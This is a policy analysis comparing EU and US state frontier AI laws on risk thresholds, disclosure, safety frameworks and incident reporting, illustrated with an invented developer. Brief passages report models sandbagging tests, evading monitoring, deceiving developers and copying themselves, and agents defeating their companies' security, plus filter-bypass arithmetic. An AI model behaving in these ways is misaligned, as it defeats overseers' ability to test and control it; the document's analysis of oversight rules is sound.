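California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. California also excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form (other than from another foundation model), from lawful federal government activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York and Illinois copied these exclusions.

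The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up across many incidents. If a model carried out 100,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but a court might well find that no one incident came near the threshold.

The definition also covers cyberattacks more narrowly than it appears to. If a criminal directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack could cause several billion dollars of damage and still fall outside the definition, because the model would be under human oversight and its user's control. This gap is strange in a law about misuse, since the clause on weapons does cover this kind of expert help.

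The EU's "systemic risk" covers risks specific to the most advanced capabilities that have a significant impact on the European market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, so a campaign to manipulate voters could qualify in the EU without being a catastrophic risk in California.

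The two lists of risks differ less than the definitions do. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess and manage: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation has no counterpart in the state laws, though the Code's cyber category also covers attacks that a person directs. A company that has prepared for the Code has therefore already studied most of the risks that California's law covers.

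### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Compute is a convenient measure because it is a single number that a developer can work out before training starts, when there is no model to test for capabilities. But the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy", and CSIS warns that better efficiency could give smaller models frontier capabilities. The thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses to answer questions, although many models do better on hard problems when they use more of it.

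In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it some of the larger model's ability for far less compute. Under the EU guidelines, the distilled model's compute total includes the larger model's compute, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The US state laws do not mention distillation. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, but the legislature removed the provision. CSIS thinks this was because the act would still not have covered small, powerful models made by other methods.

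Concern about cheap models grew after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that reportedly cost only about $6 million. CSIS notes that the total seems to have been much higher when the experiments leading up to it are included. To deal with cheaper models, a Michigan bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months.

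Outsiders often do not know how much compute a developer used. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 covers about six times as many models as the states' threshold of 10^26.

The count of models above 10^26 is almost certainly too low. All three models came out in 2025, and the list omits Anthropic and Google, which build some of the strongest models but do not publish their training compute. CSIS concludes from this list that only xAI and OpenAI would meet both the compute and revenue tests. Kodama and Chen treat Google and Anthropic as subject to the California law too, which is much more plausible. Compute estimates are more useful for companies further from the frontier. Schwab and colleagues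 use published estimates to place France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below California's threshold.

This secrecy also makes the law harder to enforce. A provider in the EU has to give the Commission its compute estimate to two significant figures, but California requires no such notice. If a company there publishes no safety framework, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is breaking the law or its models are too small to be covered. New York and Illinois will publish lists of registered large developers, which should help, but a company that wrongly considers itself exempt will not be on them.

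Capability tests would measure danger more directly, but their results depend on how hard the tester tries to bring out a model's abilities, and a developer that wants to stay exempt has a reason not to try hard. It seems better to use compute as a first filter and let a regulator add dangerous models that the filter misses, as the EU does. However, the duties for an added model begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and by then an open-weight model could already be on thousands of computers.

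California's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on the state's definitions by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first criterion, but outsiders will struggle to verify it while companies can keep the figure secret.

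## What must developers disclose, and to whom?

In the EU, developers make most of their required disclosures to regulators and to companies that build on their models. The public gets a summary of the training content and sometimes a summary of the safety work. The US states instead require developers to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, and state officials receive few documents that the public cannot read.

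### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with a partial exemption for open-weight models. The provider must prepare technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. For models released before August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

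The technical documentation is the most detailed of these. It covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices in training, where the data came from and how the provider selected it, the training compute, and the energy used. For a model with systemic risk, the provider adds its evaluation methods and results and describes any adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find weaknesses. The provider must keep the documentation up to date but only has to hand it over if the AI Office or a national authority asks. The officials must keep it confidential.

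The Code of Practice's transparency chapter turns this duty into a standard form, which shows whether each item goes to the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. National authorities must request information through the AI Office and explain why they need it. Companies that sign the chapter keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release, so an inspector can see what they had written down before a problem was discovered.

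Companies that build on a model get a narrower set of facts. The provider tells them what the model can and cannot do, which uses are allowed, how large it is, how to connect it to other software, how much text it can take in at once, and what kind of data went into it. The provider does not have to give them the compute or energy figures. If a provider explains that it tested its model mainly in English, a firm planning to sell a medical chatbot in Poland knows it has to run its own tests. Under the Code, providers should normally answer within 14 days when a firm requests more information that it needs to understand the model or meet its own legal duties.

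The copyright policy must explain how the provider finds and respects opt-outs, which are notices from rights holders excluding their work from text and data mining. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the Act requires providers to have this policy but not, explicitly, to disclose anything about it. The Code's copyright chapter encourages signatories to publish a summary of the policy. It also commits them to obey the standard file that lists the pages web crawlers should not visit, and to name a contact for complaints.

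The summary of training content is the only Article 53 document that everyone can read. Under the template the Commission issued in July 2025, providers describe the public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data they used. They give the amount of text only in broad bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For scraped material, they list the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content (smaller companies may list fewer). A photographer's small website might therefore be missing from the list even if the provider used every picture on it.

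Under the Code's safety chapter, providers of models with systemic risk also send the AI Office their safety framework and a model report without being asked. They send the framework within five business days of confirming it, and the report normally by the time the model reaches the market. They publish summaries of both only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. In practice, the provider initially judges what is necessary.

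### What the US states require

California relies much more on publication. The codified disclosure rules of SB 53, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, list ten topics that a large developer's published safety framework has to cover:

- the national, international and industry standards it incorporates
- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities
- the mitigations it applies after assessing a model
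- how it reviews assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- when it updates the framework, and when a modified model needs a new report
- how it protects the parameters of unreleased models from theft and tampering
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- the internal governance that makes sure staff follow these processes
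- how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models

The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets no minimum standard for that approach. A company that seldom uses outside evaluators could probably meet the requirement on that topic by saying so.

Large developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Tarnfield, the invented developer with the biology trial, could therefore loosen one of its thresholds on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 10 March and not publish the new framework until 31 March. An attentive reader might notice the change from the model report, due on 10 March, but only once the model was out.

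Frontier developers must publish a model report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the model's output types, restrictions on its use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under the framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report. Because developers can publish the report on the day of release, outsiders aren't guaranteed time to object beforehand.

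In its findings, which AGORA reproduces with the text of SB 53, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law made reporting mandatory but did little to standardise it. It provides no template, and each company's own framework determines when a modified model is different enough to need another report. Two developers could run almost the same biology trial and describe it so differently that nobody could compare the results.

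California's main confidential routine disclosure concerns developers' internal use of their models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Both California's and New York's statutes provide for confidential filing, although Gluck describes the summaries as part of the published report.

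This duty is weak because it covers only "any assessment" a company does. A company that does no assessments does not have to summarise anything, although it would then probably be breaking its own framework.

### Where New York and Illinois ask for more

New York's rules on frameworks and model reports are almost the same as California's. The New York State Senate's text requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Kodama and Chen read New York's wording as requiring a more detailed framework. Gluck, who compares only the verbs, thinks the difference may have little effect. Both could be right, because "in detail" adds more than "handles" does. A court or regulator will have to decide how much more detail it requires.

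New York also requires large developers to file an ownership statement. A private company lists everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only holders of 50 percent or more, and most such companies will have none. The developer renews the statement every two years or when something material changes. New York has more say over the internal-use summaries too, because its regulator must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one.

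The bigger difference between New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 may be the power to add duties later. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office may consider further publication requirements and could require developers to send it their frameworks. No California agency has a comparable power under SB 53.

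Illinois requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in machine-readable form, which should make it easier for researchers to collect them and compare companies' claims. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report from its yearly compliance audit, a company must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also file an ownership statement and renew it every year.

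The start date for Illinois model reports is unclear. The Illinois General Assembly's text delays frameworks and audits until 1 January 2028 but gives no separate date for model reports, which suggests that they are due once the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. However, the reports' risk summaries must cover assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's note from before the governor signed the bill, puts transparency reporting in 2028. The date makes little difference to companies that already publish in California.

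### One model report, item by item

Model reports mix legally required disclosures with voluntary ones. Suppose Tarnfield, a developer that has signed the EU's Code, publishes a long report with a new model that is above both the EU and California compute thresholds.

| Item in the report | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and restrictions on use | Must publish | Goes to downstream companies, and to the AI Office on request |
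| Biology trial and its results | Must publish a summary | Full account goes to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Role of outside testers | Must publish | Full account goes to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Number of parameters | Voluntary | Goes to downstream companies, and to the AI Office on request |
| Training compute | Voluntary | Goes to the AI Office in confidence |
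| Energy used in training | Voluntary | Goes to the AI Office on request |
| Main sources of training data | Not required by SB 53, but a separate law requires a summary | Must publish |
| Rival models' scores on the same tests | Voluntary | Voluntary |

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether these contain personal information or copyrighted work.

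If Tarnfield cut its report down to what SB 53 requires, readers would still learn the result of the biology trial, but not the size of the model or how much compute went into it. If one company publishes a 200-page report and another publishes a 10-page report, readers cannot tell from the length alone whether the second company has broken a rule.

### How much companies disclose

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. They use 100 indicators to check what each company discloses about matters such as training data, model size, risks and use after release, whether or not a law requires the disclosure. For the third edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they asked companies to report on themselves. Six of the 13 companies scored did not, so the researchers gathered those companies' information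 by hand and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

| Company or group | Score out of 100, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Average of all 13 companies | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40, and concludes that the earlier progress has deteriorated. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release.

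The fall of 17 points overstates how much companies changed. The researchers made several indicators harder and added new ones, so the 2024 and 2025 scores are not on the same scale. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged under 22 points, so the other nine must have averaged close to 50. Companies that submitted their own reports may also have scored higher, because they could disclose new information in them. Mistral did not prepare its own report this time and fell by 37 points, but Anthropic did not prepare one either and lost fewer than 10.

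Some of the decline is probably still real. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. The spread of scores from 14 to 95 supports that, because the scores should be closer together if competition or customers forced companies to be open.

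The index is a poor test of the new laws. It came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, and it cannot count what companies give regulators in confidence. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Those that sell general-purpose models in the EU have to document these facts for the AI Office, but doing so earns them no points on a public index. The index also does not measure whether disclosures are true or whether anyone reads them.

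### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues examine what training-data disclosures achieve. Bommasani, one of the co-authors, also works on the index, and they concede that the intended effect of each of its data indicators is unclear. They describe three gaps between the intended and actual effects of disclosure laws.

The specification gap is the mismatch between a law's goal and the information the law requires. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book. A statement that the data "includes copyrighted books" would not tell her. She would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a text and learn whether it was in the training data. No current policy they examined requires this. Someone who wants to know whether the data represents the population would need a large random sample of it, or the whole dataset. Even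 that would not show whether the model treats people fairly, because developers may or may not correct for skewed data during training.

Membership access is also difficult to provide. A simple search for matching strings of words would miss a paraphrase or a translation of the novel. Testing the model from outside is inconclusive too, because a model may have memorised a passage but not reproduce it on request. Research that Shen and colleagues cite also shows that a model can complete a passage word for word even though the passage was not in its training data.

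Disclosure rules are hard to enforce when companies must disclose more than anyone can check. Advocates of AI transparency often compare it to nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues looked at how American food labels work. In a random sample in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both federal agencies responsible for labels later stopped random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI regulators would have a harder job, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in cereal but cannot recover a list of training data from a finished model.

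California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general would probably have to use the state's general unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. An honest summary of training data could give copyright owners evidence for a much larger lawsuit. Shen and colleagues think some developers may rationally decide not to comply. They think the EU is better placed because it has a common template and a regulator that can fine companies.

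The impact gap remains even if a disclosure is detailed and true. Ordinary readers may not understand it, or may have no better product to choose. American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which have not stopped predatory lending. Companies may also respond in ways lawmakers did not want. After a new rule on sesame labelling, more foods listed sesame as an ingredient, because over-reporting it was less risky for companies than leaving it out. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of data sources in no useful order, or just write "publicly available online content".

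The argument is convincing for training data, though most of the evidence for the impact gap comes from food, mortgages and privacy notices. It applies less well to safety frameworks and model reports, which few consumers will read but journalists and researchers can. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend that lawmakers write disclosure rules with such intermediaries in mind. SB 53 also has stronger enforcement than AB 2013, because it names the attorney general as enforcer and prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

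The specification gap does apply here. A summary of the biology trial is not enough for the public to judge whether Tarnfield was right to release its model. An outside biologist would want to know how many people took part, how long they had, and whether the stand-in tasks resembled the dangerous ones, but SB 53 does not require developers to disclose any of these details.

### Redaction and selective reporting

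All three state laws let a developer redact its published documents, without asking permission, where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not require the developer to send that version to anyone, so an official who suspected that a company had redacted too much would first have to find a way to see the original.

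Developers can reasonably redact some trade secrets, since a rival could copy a training method from a detailed description. But the index suggests that companies can disclose far more than most of them do, since IBM scored 95 and has stayed in business. The comparison has limits, because IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may demand more information, and it does not compete to build the most capable models. Companies that do compete to build them probably have more to lose from disclosure, and the safety laws are aimed at their models.

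Security is the better argument for secrecy, but it covers only part of what companies might want to hide. Tarnfield can report, without helping anyone build a weapon, that outside testers got past its filter in 3 of 200 attempts, but publishing the three successful prompts could help someone build one. It makes sense to publish the numbers and give the prompts only to a regulator or auditor. The EU's rules allow for this by dividing disclosures by audience, while California's law mostly does not, because it gives officials little that the public can't read, apart from incident reports and the internal-use summaries.

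Unlike redaction, selective reporting leaves no visible mark. Suppose Tarnfield had tested its filter in three trials, in which the model group completed 14, 19 and 26 percent of the tasks, and its report mentioned only the first. The last result is more than twice the search-engine group's 12 percent, so under Tarnfield's own rule the model should not have been released. The report would have to summarise all three trials if they were assessments under the framework, but this duty would be much less clear if Tarnfield had called two of them pilot studies. The omission might still break the rule against misleading statements, but outsiders would have no reason to suspect that the other trials existed.

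Auditors can find more when they see a company's internal records. Illinois will give its auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published. The Act entitles the state's attorney general and emergency management agency to the auditor's report only with the company's redactions. However, another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected them to obtain some.

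## What must developers do to keep models safe?

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to a set sequence of risk checks, and may release a model only after judging its remaining risks acceptable. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to write their own procedures and then follow them. None of these rules sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Developers choose their own limits, but the EU makes them justify the choice in much more detail than the states do.

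### Finding and measuring risks

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to (a) evaluate the models, (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks, (c) report serious incidents, and (d) protect the models and their hardware. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) expands these four duties into ten commitments over 40 pages.

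A signatory starts with a safety framework, which it must approve at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework explains how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards each level of risk requires. It also includes the company's estimate of when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning.

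The company then identifies the model's risks, as point (b) requires. Every signatory has to examine the four risks the Code names, which include weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, and the Code's examples include major accidents, threats to privacy and the concentration of power. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as a beginner making a biological weapon with the model's help.

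To analyse the risks, the company combines model evaluations, which point (a) requires, with outside evidence such as incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. Article 55 calls for "standardised protocols", but the Code sets conditions for a good test rather than prescribing a particular one. The results must be reproducible and hold outside the test setting. Evaluators must try at least as hard as people who might misuse the model to bring out its abilities. Where appropriate, they get a version with the fewest safeguards, because they would learn little from a model that refuses every question about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

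The company uses all this to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can give a probability, but a word such as "moderate" is also enough, which makes companies' estimates hard to compare.

The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, stresses evaluating a model before it first reaches the market. The Code adds lighter tests during training at points the company chooses, such as after using a certain amount of compute.

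### Deciding whether to proceed

Point (b) requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify by how much. Under the Code, the risks must be "acceptable" by criteria that each provider writes into its own framework. For each of the four named risks, the provider defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model can do. The provider must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.

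The company may proceed if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment. The commitment covers development and internal use as well as release, so a bad enough result could require a company to pause training.

According to LexisNexis (2025), the March 2025 draft of the Code removed key performance indicators and gave companies more freedom in how they met its aims. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that fixing that level in advance stops them from changing it when a release is near.

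### Safeguards and weight security

The Code gives examples of safeguards but doesn't require specific ones. A company can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or initially give access only to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them and suit the way the company releases the model. For example, a filter on the company's servers won't protect an open-weight model, because people run their own copies.

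A thief with a copy of the model's weights (its parameters) could also run the model without the filter, which is why point (d) requires cybersecurity. The Code makes each signatory specify the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside groups with roughly the skill of ten experienced professionals, several months to work and a budget of up to €1 million. They must also include insiders, including employees who are spies and the AI model itself. A signatory must include foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack, but the developer of a leading model could not plausibly claim that it doesn't.

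The Code is far more specific about security than about dangerous capabilities. Signatories keep a register of every device that stores a model's weights, encrypt the weights, and check at least every six months who has access to them. They run background checks on staff who could get access, and isolate models so that they can't copy themselves to outside systems. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. It can skip the security commitment for a model that is less capable than another model anyone can already download.

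Point (b) also covers risks from a model's use, so the work continues after release. Signatories collect information about misuse and give independent researchers free access to the model. They generally update the model report for their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. If that happens, they may also have to withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its developer needs to be more confident before releasing it.

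### What the state laws leave to developers

The three state laws contain almost none of this detail. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, but the developer chooses the tests, how hard its evaluators try, and which results count as too dangerous.

Kodama and Chen note that a developer must also disclose how it protects its models' weights and can be fined if it doesn't follow those practices. A company that discloses only weak protections therefore only has to maintain those.

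These laws would probably allow a framework under which the chief executive considers the test results and then decides whether to release the model. A company with that rule could release a model after an alarming result without breaking its framework, as long as the chief executive had considered the result.

Beyond this, the states mostly encourage developers to do more rather than require it. In the text AGORA reproduces, California's legislature wrote that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and New York's legislature repeated the sentence, but neither made due care a separate duty. California and Illinois also encourage developers to match or exceed the industry's best disclosure practices.

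### A threshold crossed two weeks before release

Suppose Tarnfield, the invented developer, plans to release a model on 15 March 2028 and gets the results of its biology trial on 1 March. The model group's 30 percent is more than double the search-engine group's 12 percent, so Tarnfield can't release the model without added protection under its framework.

Because it has signed the Code, Tarnfield must hold the model back in the EU while it adds protection. Once it has built a filter, it must reassess the biological risk, including how well the filter resists attempts to get around it. It need not repeat tests for other risks if they are still valid. Even so, a new trial of 20 working days would run to late March if it began at once, and Tarnfield must build the filter first. It will have to postpone the release or be ready to explain to the AI Office why a faster test was good enough.

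In the repeat trial, the model group completes 14 percent of the tasks, below the 24 percent that would trigger the rule. If that means 7 successes in 50 independent attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 26 percent, so the true rate could still be above the threshold. With 70 successes in 500 attempts, the interval would shrink to between 11 and 17 percent. The search-engine group's 12 percent is uncertain too. The Code requires a safety margin for this uncertainty but lets Tarnfield choose its size.

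Tarnfield doesn't need the AI Office's permission to release the model. If the AI Office considers Tarnfield to be acting in good faith, the company can release the model with only an interim model report that gives its reasons for proceeding, and submit the rest within 15 working days.

In the three US states, Tarnfield must also hold the model back, but only because its own framework requires added protection. The filter alone would meet that requirement, and Tarnfield would have to repeat the trial only if it had promised to. If it released the model without the filter, California could fine it at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to have this duty. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)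 gives the same two figures for Illinois.

Tarnfield could also try to keep its release date by raising the threshold, since the states would let it publish the change after releasing the model. CSET slightly overstates the Code's protection in saying that it prevents such changes, because the Code allows updates to a framework and its two-week deadline does not clearly apply to them. However, Tarnfield would have to send the AI Office the new version promptly and justify why risks under the looser limit were still acceptable, and an approaching release date would be a poor reason.

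| Question | EU, for a Code signatory | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Did Tarnfield have to test for biological risk? | Yes, with state-of-the-art methods | It had to assess the risk, but chose the method |
| Must it test the new filter? | Yes, including against deliberate attack | Only if its framework requires this |
| May it raise its threshold? | Yes, with reasons given to the AI Office | Yes, with reasons published within 30 days |
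| Must it withhold the model? | Yes, until it judges the risks acceptable | Yes, until it adds protection or changes its rule |

Article 55 does not expressly ban a company that hasn't signed the Code from releasing a model. But a provider that found a serious risk and did nothing about it could hardly claim to have mitigated that risk, as the article requires.

### The ban New York removed

New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human intervention. Developers also had to put appropriate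 safeguards in place before release. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as a court order to stop the violation.

This ban would have applied regardless of what a developer had written in its own framework. Tarnfield could not have avoided it by raising its threshold, and a rival whose framework only required the chief executive to consider the results would have faced the same test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) misleadingly lists the ban under "strict liability". Strict liability normally applies however careful a company has been, but a court deciding whether a risk was unreasonable would probably consider the company's precautions.

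Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. She objected in her memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was fair, since the bill never defined an unreasonable risk. Lawmakers could have defined it or asked a regulator to, but they instead replaced the bill with something close to California's law and dropped the ban, the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the court orders.

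The ban may have been in force for about a week. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. Pozza and colleagues say Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, which puts the 90th day on 19 March 2026. She signed the replacement on 27 March.

The new version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is broader in one respect. The original counted harm by a person who misused a model only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the misuse was a foreseeable, probable consequence of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the new version omits this language. The only express bar on deployment left in the Act is administrative. A large developer may not deploy a frontier model in the state unless it has a current ownership statement on file and has paid its share of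 the regulator's costs.

### How reliable are tests and safeguards?

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. It also reports that models have become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. The Code requires evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms, but they cannot yet rule out such underperformance.

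Tests can also overstate a model's danger. Tarnfield's stand-in tasks might be much easier than making a real weapon, and its trial would then raise a false alarm. A developer that wants to release on time has a reason to look harder for this kind of error than for the kind that makes a model seem safer than it is.

Safeguards have improved, according to Bengio and colleagues, but determined users can still sometimes obtain harmful answers. Evidence on how well most safeguards work outside the laboratory is limited. Success rates for single attempts can also be misleading. Outside testers got past Tarnfield's filter in 3 of 200 attempts, or 1.5 percent. If every attempt had that chance, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be:

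P = 1 − 0.985^n

If each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 1.5 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 46 attempts and a 78 percent chance in 100. Developers therefore combine several safeguards. If a second one independently caught 90 percent of what got past the filter, an attacker would need about 460 attempts for a 50 percent chance, which would give the developer more time to notice and close the account. In practice, the same trick may get past both safeguards, so the real benefit is probably smaller. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because users can remove many of the safeguards without the developer seeing it.

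In 2026, AI agents defeated their own companies' security measures, which raises doubts about how well companies can control their models. The Code at least requires companies to plan for this by treating the model as a possible insider threat, whereas the state laws let companies choose their own precautions.

### Who should set the standards?

These weaknesses are the best argument for letting developers write their own standards. If nobody knows which biology test predicts real danger, a legislature that picks one may force companies to spend months on the wrong one. Officials might also set too lax a limit and give companies an excuse to do no more. A company can replace a poor test in weeks and adopt a stricter limit than any legislature would pass.

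The AI Alliance, an industry group, made a broader case against New York's original bill. According to *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the group argued that developers cannot foresee every harm, that paperwork would distract them from safety work, and that companies would keep advanced models out of New York. The first objection is somewhat weak because the bill prohibited unreasonable risks of very large harms, and developers already test for most of those. The paperwork objection is fairer, but it also applies to frameworks that developers write themselves.

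*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that government agencies should be able to turn the industry's best practices into minimum safety measures and hold companies to them. The original New York bill appealed to the group because it gave the public recourse against a company that failed to take reasonable precautions.

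Developers who write their own rules also have an incentive to keep them vague. Tarnfield made a precise promise, so California can fine it for breaking it, while a rival with a vague framework can release an equally dangerous model without penalty. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to promise less. Public criticism may discourage this, but only if outsiders read the frameworks closely.

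Some lawmakers want to close this gap. In May 2026, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a follow-up bill that would require the state's new AI office to set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review those standards every year. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) records that the bill went to committee the day he introduced it. A federal bill from 2025 would have gone further by banning the release of covered models unless the developer took part in government testing, with penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

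The disagreement is partly about whether government has the expertise. According to GovAI, California still lacks enough capacity to evaluate models, and a regulator that cannot run a biology trial is poorly placed to choose the passing score. But it can set useful minimums without choosing that score. The Code already specifies encryption, access checks and reasonable testing times, because engineers broadly know what good practice is in those areas. The states could adopt similar rules. They could also require every large developer to name, before testing, a result that would stop a release, and to wait a few weeks before any looser limit takes effect. Tarnfield could then still choose its own threshold, but it could not loosen it on 1 March to allow a launch on 15 March.

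## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast?

Tests and safeguards sometimes fail, so the frontier laws also require developers to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. California allows 15 days. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours once their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have between 2 and 15 days, depending on the type of harm. But many dangerous events don't have to be reported under any of these rules, because the definitions of a reportable incident mostly cover harm that has already happened.

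### What counts as an incident

California's law uses the term "critical safety incident". In the text that AGORA reproduces, it covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
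- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

The rule on deception does not apply in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. Without this exception, a developer that tested whether its model would deceive it might have to report every test in which the model did so.

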